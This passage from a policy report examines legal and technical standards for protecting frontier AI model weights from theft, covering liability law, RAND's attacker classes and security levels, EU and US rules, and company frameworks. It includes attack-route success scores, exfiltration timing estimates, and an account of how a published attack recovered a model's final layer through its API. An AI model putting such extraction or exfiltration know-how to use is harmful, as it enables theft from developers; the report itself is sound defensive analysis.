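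A court applying trade secret law would probably start from the developer's $500 million. It would conclude that the developer could sue the thief even without having taken the measure.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers to consider cost, likelihood and severity, though it doesn't prescribe Hand's formula. If the model memorised a few thousand email addresses and a leak would cost their owners $1 million in total, the measure would be worth only $50,000 to them, and the argument for it would be even weaker than under trade secret law. If a leak instead exposed six million people, as the Bulgarian tax agency's breach did, and each lost the €510 that one claimant there asked for, the losses would total about €3 billion. The measure would then be worth about €150 million and would pass. Article 32 could therefore be stricter or laxer than trade secret law, depending mostly on what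 the model memorised rather than on how dangerous it is.

Courts can count the missing losses under negligence law. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* applies that law directly to stolen weights. In one example, an insider steals a model that its developer guarded poorly against insiders, and uses it to kill many people. The victims couldn't rely on product liability, because nobody had sold or distributed the model. They could sue for negligence, since the general duty of care includes taking care not to enable a criminal. Courts sometimes make an exception to this duty for crimes by third parties, but often don't when someone steals a dangerous object and the harm is severe and highly foreseeable. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal misuse.

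Other lawyers reach similar conclusions about the general duty. According to an article in Lawfare, a developer may have to pay damages for negligently storing an AI system, as well as for negligently developing or releasing one. Bryan Choi argued in Lawfare in 2024 that courts needn't wait for legislation before hearing negligence claims against developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have written a duty of reasonable care into statute.

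It therefore seems possible to use data protection law to identify the likely attackers and negligence law to identify the losses, although nobody appears to have proposed exactly this. Victims would still have trouble proving their case. Under Article 32 the controller must show that its security was appropriate, but in a negligence case the victim must show that it wasn't. Ramakrishnan suggests letting juries infer negligence from a model's plain malfunction alone. That wouldn't help here, because a stolen model that works as the thief intends hasn't malfunctioned. The victim would also have to prove that the attacker used this model, without the usage logs that a developer keeps for its own customers.

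### Vague before the event, unfair after it

A developer deciding whether to spend the $50 million wants to know what a court will expect, and the word *reasonable* gives it little guidance. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the EU board's draft guidelines, calls them "a good legal map but a poor engineering standard". It objects to their "adversarial sprawl", because the board lists many possible attackers without clear rules on when each becomes relevant. The objection would apply more strongly to weights, because the developer's most expensive decision is whether to plan for a foreign intelligence agency.

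Courts judge a company's precautions in hindsight. Fathom sympathises with a juror who must decide whether an AI company acted reasonably ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. People who know that a theft happened tend to find it more predictable than it was, so a jury may demand precautions that nobody would have thought sensible beforehand.

Existing laws offer some protection against hindsight. The EU's top court refuses to treat a successful attack as proof of poor security, and the duPont court excused owners from guarding against espionage they couldn't reasonably have anticipated. Ramakrishnan adds that American judges can dismiss weak negligence claims before a jury hears them. These protections direct judges' attention to what the developer knew and when, though they don't eliminate hindsight.

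It would also help if developers kept good records. A company that wrote down in 2026 which attackers it expected, and why, would have evidence of its reasoning from before any later disaster. But Ramakrishnan warns that such records can help plaintiffs by showing that the company knew about a risk, which may expose it to punitive damages. A self-interested developer might therefore prefer not to investigate. Article 32 reduces that temptation, since a controller with no records will struggle to prove that its measures were appropriate.

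### Rare catastrophes

Past cases are a poor guide to events that have hardly ever happened. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers struggled to predict cyberattacks. They had little data because most organisations didn't have to report incidents, and attackers changed their methods in response to new defences. Insurers did not expect the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response. The probability that a frontier model is stolen and a catastrophe follows is even harder to estimate, and nobody can give a reliable value for *P*.

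But Hand had no numbers either. He noted that the harbour was crowded in wartime, that tugs were constantly moving barges, and that haste made careless work likely in the short January days. He concluded only that it was fair to require an attendant during working hours. A court can also calculate how much a measure must reduce the risk to justify its cost. If a theft would cost society $20 billion, a $50 million measure pays for itself by cutting the chance of theft by a quarter of a percentage point. Experts who disagree about whether it would cut the chance by two points or eight could still agree that it would cut it by more than a quarter of a point.

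When the possible loss is large enough, this approach no longer limits the precautions a developer must take. If a theft could cost $1 trillion, the same measure would be worth buying even if it reduced the probability of theft by only 1 in 20,000, and so would almost any other security measure. The developer would again have to plan for the strongest attacker imaginable. Hand's formula has no cut-off for remote dangers, so a standard for weights would need to take one from elsewhere, such as the rule in data protection law that an insignificant likelihood doesn't count.

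### When the whole industry is careless

Courts often decide what is reasonable by looking at what others in the trade do. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, they are racing each other, and each can defend its own security by pointing to what the others do.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let an industry set its own standard in this way. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Hand, who also wrote this judgment, recounted that the tugs had no working radios on which they could have heard the weather warnings in time to take shelter. He held the tugs liable even though only one company routinely equipped its tugs with radios. He reasoned that an entire trade may lag behind, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard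 will not excuse their omission".

Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a developer couldn't defend weak protection merely by showing that its competitors' was equally weak. But the radios at issue in that case were cheap, fairly reliable and already on sale. The case is therefore useful against a developer that neglects protection it could buy, but much less useful where nobody has yet built the protection, which may be true of protection against the most capable states.

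Ramakrishnan mentions a possible statute that would go further. It would impose extra penalties on a developer that negligently caused a catastrophe, and make its directors personally liable, if a comparable developer had been using a precaution that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. The most careful company would in effect set the standard for the rest, much as the one line with radios did in 1928.

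### Rules against standards

All of this could push a legislature towards a rule that tells developers in advance exactly what to install. Louis Kaplow's 1992 article, the usual starting point in law and economics, compares rules and standards by when someone has to do the work of deciding what they require. For a rule, lawmakers do most of that work before anyone acts. Under a standard, each company has to predict what a court will want, and the court then has to decide. A rule is therefore usually more efficient when the same situation comes up often, as with speeding.

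Cases involving frontier weights are rare, there are few developers, their systems differ, and the technology may change before a legislature finishes its work. All of this favours a standard over a detailed rule. But the rarity of cases also undermines a standard, because courts make standards clearer by applying them. Negligence law became clearer for drivers because courts decided thousands of crash cases. Courts may see one weight theft in a decade, or none, so the standard would stay vague for developers much longer than it did for drivers.

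The sensible choice is probably a mixture of a general duty and specific requirements, which already exists for payment cards. Stalla-Bourdillon describes how an industry standard, PCI DSS, gives the general duty of security some concrete content by limiting how companies may store card numbers and requiring them to transform the data. *Anonymisation After SRB* proposes something similar for anonymous data. A controller would get a rebuttable presumption in its favour if it used recognised methods, tested them, restricted access and brought in an independent auditor.

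The same arrangement for weights would give developers a list to work from, and a court could still find that the list had fallen behind, as Hand found that the tug industry's practice had. Somebody competent would have to write and revise the list, and it would have to cover the servers that run the model, which the encryption rule in export control law leaves out.

### Strict liability

A legislature could also abandon the reasonable-attacker standard and make developers pay for the harm caused by stolen weights, whoever stole them. American courts already apply this rule, called strict liability, to activities that remain dangerous even when people are careful. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* adds a comparison to nuclear waste.

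The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model bill that would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and to catastrophes such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The developer would be liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by its model", which, read literally, includes harm done with a stolen copy.

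This is attractive for weight theft because the developer would have to count society's $20 billion loss as its own, so it would buy the $50 million measure without a court having to define the expected attacker. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that liability also spares governments from deciding in advance how dangerous AI is. A company that thinks the danger is small can act on that view at its own financial risk.

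Ramakrishnan objects that developers don't collect all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm would lead them to withhold useful things, such as frank answers to medical questions. This is persuasive about ordinary misuse but less so about theft. Liability for theft gives developers a reason to improve security, which they can do without restricting what their models answer. But it might also make them reluctant to share weights with hospitals or universities.

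His other objection is harder to answer, and it concerns bankruptcy. In his example, a developer worth $5 billion chooses between three safety regimes to prevent a $200 billion catastrophe. Working through his figures gives these expected costs, in millions of dollars:

| Regime | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence, if the advanced regime is reasonable care | Society's cost |
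|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so the basic regime is its cheapest option. Under negligence, the advanced regime becomes the cheapest because adopting it lets the developer escape liability. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the better incentive, but on his own numbers that incentive isn't strong enough. If a court would accept nothing less than the comprehensive regime, the developer would still do best to buy the basic one for $10 million and risk bankruptcy. Its expected total cost would be $60 million, compared with $200 million for the comprehensive regime. Society would be far better off with the comprehensive regime, but neither kind of liability would lead the developer to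 adopt it. Ramakrishnan thinks that lawsuits aren't enough on their own and that governments must also regulate in advance.

Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about dangers that no precaution would have prevented. Weil holds that negligence doesn't cover these, because a court can't name the step that the developer should have taken. Theft by a top intelligence agency could be one such danger. Ramakrishnan replies that an activity can itself be negligent if nobody can do it without unreasonable risk, and cites Lord Reid's remark in the House of Lords case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) that cricket shouldn't be played on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. For weights, this would mean that a developer who can't protect a sufficiently dangerous model shouldn't train it. It isn't clear that many judges would be willing to rule that way.

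### Insurance

Compulsory insurance might solve the bankruptcy problem, since the insurer would pay what the developer couldn't and would want to see good security before providing cover. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises Weil's proposal for strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Weil and Arnold (2025) caution that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that doesn't have to pay for harm has little to insure.

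Cyber insurance has a discouraging record. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers mostly assessed customers with questionnaires that missed important technical details, then set premiums by revenue or industry. Companies that improved their security often paid no less. Insurers who wanted closer inspections risked losing customers to less demanding competitors. They also had little evidence about which safeguards worked, partly because lawyers didn't always want investigators to record which ones were in place when an attack succeeded. Insurers can't reward AI developers for good security unless they can tell which developers have it.

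Many insurers are choosing not to cover AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that by April 2026 US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Several start-ups are trying to make coverage available by helping insurers price the risk. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI replying to Schwarcz and Wolff, an employee of one of these start-ups asks whether insurers will spread good practice or merely protect their customers from lawsuits.

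## Expert-defined security levels and the rules that use them

To judge a developer's security, a court or an insurer needs a way to describe how capable an attacker is. The best-known scale for model weights comes from a 2024 RAND report that listed 38 ways an attacker could reach the weights. RAND meant the scale to inform security teams and did not present it as a complete standard, but engineers and rule-makers have since built on it.

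### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the staff, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the definitions unchanged.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
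| OC2 | One broadly capable person with their own tools | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure, or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with a state's resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
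| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, and state infrastructure built over decades | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, not the people who run them. A capable hacking group that sends out untargeted phishing emails is running an OC2 operation, even if it could do much more. The OC4 budget works out to only $100,000 a person, which would barely cover their pay. This figure makes sense because the budget covers a single operation and the state has already paid for the tools. RAND thinks the leading nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so these operations are less unusual than they sound.

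RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because it considers the cost of defending against each comparable. But the defences only partly overlap, so a developer could stop every criminal syndicate and still have its weights stolen by a senior researcher.

### How RAND estimated each class's chances

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials, 14 staff of frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It put a route on its list if there was evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several of them testified to attacks that weren't public. The 38 routes fall into nine categories:

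- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion.

The experts then helped score how likely each class was to succeed by each route. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds a band of 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. This selection from RAND's scores shows how much the chances vary by route:

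| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
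| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remained, so these scores are not the chances of losing the weights. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic protection, so a well-defended developer should do better than the scores suggest. However, each score covers a single operation. If an attack has a 10% chance of working and ten groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

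### What expert judgement can show

Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or descriptions, so RAND based its scores on what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an average. It also threw out estimates that known evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers couldn't do something it had already done. This correction is sensible but lopsided, because a recorded attack can disprove a claim of infeasibility, but even years without one can't rule out that attackers succeeded unnoticed. RAND thinks its scores are more likely to understate the threat.

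The interviews are most useful for showing where experts agree. The experts largely agreed about what the three weaker classes of attacker can do, ordinary digital attacks, and the danger from insiders. They disagreed much more about states, spying equipment and physical break-ins. Most thought the AI-specific attacks were highly uncertain, and RAND marked those scores as liable to change quickly. AI tools that give one person the skills of a team could also make the staff numbers in the class definitions out of date.

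Nobody has tested the scores against a representative set of attempted thefts, since victims and thieves both keep quiet. Many of the experts also had a stake in the results. AI company staff know the systems best, but their employers would pay for whatever RAND recommended, while security specialists may gain from a frightening estimate. A judge could reasonably rely on the scores for criminals and hobbyists, but in a dispute about a foreign intelligence agency, each side could probably find a qualified expert to support it.

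### From attackers to security levels

RAND matched the five classes with five security levels. A system at SL1 can likely stop OC1 attacks, and each level through SL4 can likely stop attacks from the matching class. For SL5, RAND says only that one "could plausibly" claim that such a system stops most OC5 operations.

RAND initially assigned each measure to the level matching the weakest attacker class that scored above 1 on the attack the measure blocks. For example, OC4 is the weakest class that scored above 1 on getting an agent hired, so a measure aimed only at that attack belongs at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists in discussions with the experts. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

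- **SL1** relies on commercial security products, multifactor login and basic access control.
- **SL2** adds guarded data centres, a managed store for encryption keys, monitoring of every copy of the weights, and outside reviews. Its threat model leaves out insiders.
- **SL3** adds an insider-threat programme, interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them, and a second independent layer of security.
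- **SL4** has four independent layers, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, and confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it.
- **SL5** has eight layers, stores the weights on a completely isolated network, and matches the protection the US government gives its most sensitive intelligence.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts broadly agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

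RAND treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", although it can mean up to a one-in-five chance of success. An engineer deciding where to spend money first might accept that, but a data protection regulator, who asks whether a likelihood is insignificant, probably wouldn't. A developer therefore can't assume that reaching the right RAND level satisfies a legal test.

### Buying time with a narrow connection

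A model's size can help to protect it. To copy a file of *S* bytes over a connection that carries *R* bits a second, a thief needs

*T* = 8*S* / *R*

seconds. A one-terabyte weight file contains 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, so sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second link takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At ten gigabits a second it takes 13 minutes, and at one megabit a second it takes 93 days.

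A limit on outgoing traffic slows a theft but doesn't stop it by itself. The developer still has to notice the theft and cut the connection, so the limit works best with good detection. In 2024, Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights in its systems, which would raise an alarm when an intruder accessed them. A limit that makes the theft take 22 hours is useful to a team that investigates alarms within an hour, but not to one that reads its logs once a week.

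A thief might shorten the 22-hour transfer to about five and a half hours by storing the weights at lower precision, which could cut the file to a quarter of its size. An insider could avoid the network altogether by carrying the file out on a portable drive. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate work.

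Both views may be right for different systems. One megabit a second can carry roughly 31,000 tokens a second, assuming four bytes a token, which could serve many researchers inside a company. A service that sends 50 tokens a second to each of a million people at once needs 1.6 gigabits a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the terabyte in under an hour and a half.

### The SL5 standard

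A non-profit task force of engineers and security strategists set out to make SL5, which is not yet possible, available to AI developers by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026) lists 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chains. The controls build on an existing NIST catalogue of security controls and focus on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and special chips.

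Under the draft, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network with no outside connection. Hardware limits the data leaving each enclave, so even an undetected intruder can't send the weights out in a useful time. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media. Each enclave must fit in one building, which could make it impractical to train a single model across several sites.

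Such isolation would ruin a public chatbot, but Thiergart and colleagues' main example is a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more by using its best model for that research than by selling access to it. If developers do move that way, the objection that commercial models have to stay online becomes weaker, though it would still apply to a company that depends on selling access to its strongest model.

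The task force says in its draft that it doesn't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted links between distant buildings can withstand attack by a state. The task force drew on engineers from AI companies, and it thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief but warns that this doesn't imply their endorsement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

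### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A better training method can be harder to protect than a weight file, which is large and kept in a known place, because the method may be a few lines of code that a researcher can explain in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scheme to these "algorithmic insights", with 44 attack routes in the same nine categories. Six of the routes are new, and limits on outgoing data do little against any of them. They include reading a colleague's screen, drawing information out of staff in conversation, and the risk from former employees.

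The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people have all of it. This slows research, and at the highest levels a company might also have to restrict its staff's travel and communications. A company may therefore choose different levels for different secrets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

The new study asked 20 experts for yes-or-no answers on whether an attack was feasible, and RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A middle score could therefore mean that the experts were split, whereas in 2024 it meant roughly even odds.

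### Scoring the attack instead of the attacker

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, starts from a particular attack and measures how hard it is. Evaluators assign points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access, and equipment the attack requires, and a higher total means a harder attack. They do not score the attacker's motive or money separately.

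Suppose an outsider tricks an employee into revealing a password, then uses it to copy an unencrypted backup of the weights from cloud storage. Under the points table in the scheme's 2017 evaluation manual, one could score the attack like this:

| Factor | Assumption | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to two weeks | 2 |
| Expertise | Proficient, but not an expert | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Details that the developer shares only under confidentiality agreements | 3 |
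| Window of opportunity | Easy access | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **9** |

Nine points or fewer means that an attacker with "Basic" potential could succeed, so a product open to this attack would receive no rating for resistance. If the developer moved the backup to an isolated network in a guarded building, the window of opportunity would become "difficult", which is worth ten points. The total would rise to 18, which is two bands higher, in the "Moderate" band (14 to 19).

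This method makes each assumption visible. A court that disagreed about the attacker's access could change one line and see whether the result changed. The scoring still depends on the evaluator's judgement, and the points aren't probabilities. The method also suits a smart card better than a company, because an evaluator can examine most of the ways into a card. A company's security depends on the easiest attack against it, which the evaluator may not think of.

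### Which attacker each legal test seems to require

None of the legal tests refers to RAND's classes, and no court or regulator appears to have matched the tests to the classes. The following table is this report's own interpretation of how they match for a developer with valuable closed weights.

| Legal test | Closest class | Reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK motivated intruder, basic version | OC1 | A competent person using public resources and ordinary enquiries | For high-value data, the regulator expects a stronger intruder, perhaps OC3 |
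| Means reasonably likely to be used (Recital 26) | OC2 to OC3 | Likely parties can include criminals and rogue staff | Illegal means count only if there is evidence of a concrete risk, and states may count too |
| Security appropriate to the risk (Article 32) | OC3 | Criminals and insiders are ordinary threats to a valuable file | The test weighs only the risks from personal data, which may be small |
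| Reasonable measures (trade secrets) | OC2, plus some insiders | Courts expect locks, agreements and limited access, but not defence against extraordinary espionage | Rivals and departing employees belong to OC3 |
| Export controls | OC4 to OC5 | The feared recipient is usually a hostile state | The rules prescribe encryption and licences, and mostly don't require defences that would stop such a state |

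The last two rows show that identifying the attacker a law is concerned with doesn't establish that the law requires defenses capable of stopping it. Trade secret owners worry about industrial spies, whom RAND puts in OC3, but a court may be satisfied with precautions that wouldn't reliably stop them. The gap between the attacker and the required security is wider under export control law. The withdrawn rule on ECCN 4E091 was aimed at countries with some of the world's best hackers, but its security conditions applied only to weights held under a particular exception.

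No test in the table clearly requires a private developer to withstand OC5 attacks. Article 32 could come closest for a model that had memorised very sensitive data about millions of people, but the developer could reply that the necessary defences don't yet exist. If the public needs protection against such attacks, new rules will probably have to provide it.

### The European Code's Security Goal

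The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) explains how. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signing the code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in another way.

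Under Commitment 6, each developer sets a Security Goal that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and it must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. This is very close to a reasonable-attacker standard for weights, since the developer proposes the attackers but can't limit them to hobbyists.

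The Code's wording leaves developers a good deal of room to decide which attackers to plan for. It doesn't mention states, so a developer could argue that it has no reason to expect a state attacker, though this would be hard to argue for a model that governments plainly want. The Code also requires protection against insiders without specifying how skilled or well placed they are, so a company might plan for a careless engineer but not for a systems administrator working for a foreign government.

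The security measures listed in Appendix 4 of the Code include encrypting stored weights, recording where every copy is, limiting who can access the weights, checking those people's backgrounds, and bringing in independent reviewers. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change. Like the payment card rules, the Security Goal and the appendix together combine a general duty with specific requirements.

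The European Commission exempts a model from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. For other models, the duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The exemption, like the one in the withdrawn US export rule, follows the marginal risk argument. But because it compares "capabilities" in general, it is unclear whether it covers a closed model that is worse than an open one at most things but better at finding software flaws. A cautious regulator would want each dangerous capability compared separately.

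The developer reports its Security Goal and defences to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. It must explain how the defences meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's report, and supply any independent security reviews. It can redact the report only where national security law requires it, so the AI Office sees far more than the public does. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act. A report can still describe defences that work badly in practice, so the value of this check depends on the reviewers and on how closely the AI Office questions them.

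### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". That phrase covers every possible thief, but the law sets no level of attacker capability that developers must defend against. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published a sample framework that marks which passages come from SB 53 and which from the European Code, so one document can serve both.

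Under SB 53, a developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that commits to little in its framework and follows it complies with the law. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign agency could copy a model and use it secretly for years without meeting that part of the definition.

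New York's legislature went further when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill called for reasonable protections that would reduce the risk of serious harm from unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors". That would have been a reasonable-attacker standard with a fairly strong attacker. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Like that law, the agreed version depends heavily on what developers say they will do. It is due to take effect in January 2027, and it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

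### What the companies promise

The companies' own frameworks therefore matter a great deal. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared several of them with the European Code's requirement to name an attacker. The frameworks differ in how clearly they name one.

Anthropic's 2025 policy was the most explicit about its limits. For its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would check whether a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. In RAND's terms, it covered the outside criminals in OC3 but not the most dangerous insiders in that class, so a developer that met the standard couldn't claim to have reached SL3.

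Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and last amended it in May. Earlier versions had assumed that governments would help companies defend against states, which no company could do alone, and Anthropic had come to doubt that this help would come. Under the new policy, it publishes safety goals in a roadmap and estimates the remaining danger in risk reports. This could be more honest than a fixed promise, because Anthropic can admit in a risk report that a capable state might succeed in stealing the weights. It also makes it harder to say that the company has broken its word. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer.

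Google DeepMind borrows most directly from RAND's security levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends security roughly at SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders or organised criminal groups, SL3 doesn't cover states, and SL4 excludes only states' top-priority operations. The requirements for each level are public, but DeepMind presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry, which is weaker than a promise to reach them even if other developers don't.

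The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security as a model's capabilities reach the thresholds it calls High and Critical. It describes the kinds of controls OpenAI would use, such as layered defences and strict access management, but doesn't tie them to one of RAND's classes, so it excludes no attacker by name. An outsider therefore can't tell whether OpenAI means to stop a criminal syndicate or an intelligence agency. The lack of named exclusions doesn't necessarily mean the framework is more ambitious than Anthropic's, which lists them.

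### Who checks

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) also studied how to make companies follow security rules by examining seven American compliance systems in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a system needs a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, ways to verify that companies meet them, and penalties or lost benefits for those that don't. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more security gaps appeared.

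SB 53 has penalties but little verification, since it doesn't provide for inspectors to test a developer's defences. The European Code has better verification, with a regulator that reads full reports and can obtain independent reviews, but its requirements are loose because each developer decides which attackers it must defend against. The companies' own frameworks carry no outside penalties, and most have no outside inspector with power to act.

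Mitch and colleagues rate four approaches by how much security each would achieve. Voluntary cooperation between companies and government rates low, an industry certificate medium to low, and approval as a condition of selling to the federal government medium. Only mandatory standards enforced by the government rate high, and only those would be designed to stop hostile states. They would also burden developers the most. These ratings are judgements too, based on case studies and interviews. They don't establish whether the extra security is worth the burden, which depends on how dangerous a stolen model would be.

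The mandatory option would include inspections and government penetration tests, in which officials try to break in. These tests would address a weakness in all the written rules, since a developer can name OC4 as its expected attacker without knowing whether it could stop an OC4 attack. Government hackers are among the few people who could imitate one.

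## Experiments on the cost of extraction and fine-tuning attacks

RAND had to ask experts how likely an attack was to succeed, but researchers can carry out attacks that need only an ordinary account or a downloaded model and measure what they cost. The results matter to the legal tests because data protection law takes into account the cost and time needed to identify someone, and trade secret law doesn't protect what outsiders can readily work out by proper means.

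Published prices usually cover only queries or rented computing, not the researchers' pay or failed attempts, so inventing an attack costs far more than the listed price. Someone who later repeats the attack using the paper, and often the code, may spend little more than that price.

### Recovering part of a model through its API

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. They had OpenAI's permission but no inside information, and they used the same API as any customer.

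The attack works because a model's outputs contain traces of its shape. To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. If the vocabulary has *l* tokens and the internal list has *h* numbers, the last layer is a table of weights *W* with *l* rows and *h* columns, and

*z* = *W* *g*

where *g* is the internal list and *z* is the list of scores. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same *h* columns. A paint shop that mixes thousands of shades from three pigments has the same problem, since a customer who measures enough shades can work out that there are only three. Someone who collects lists of scores finds that after *h* of them, every new list is a combination of earlier ones. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model that the researchers used as a check, this happened at 2,048,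 which is its true internal size.

The same lists also let the attacker recover *W*, but only multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that can't be determined from the outputs. OpenAI's API didn't show customers all the scores, but the researchers could reconstruct them by using two of its settings together.

Recovering the layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of the larger GPT-3.5, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the internal size, at a cost of $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were exactly correct. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not do so in order to protect the weights.

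OpenAI also asked them not to publish the internal size of GPT-3.5. In the same month, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) gave its own estimate of about 4,096, which an outsider could obtain for under $1,000.

The $20 attack recovers only one layer, so it would not give an attacker a working copy of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, *W* has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million weights, 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, it is 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

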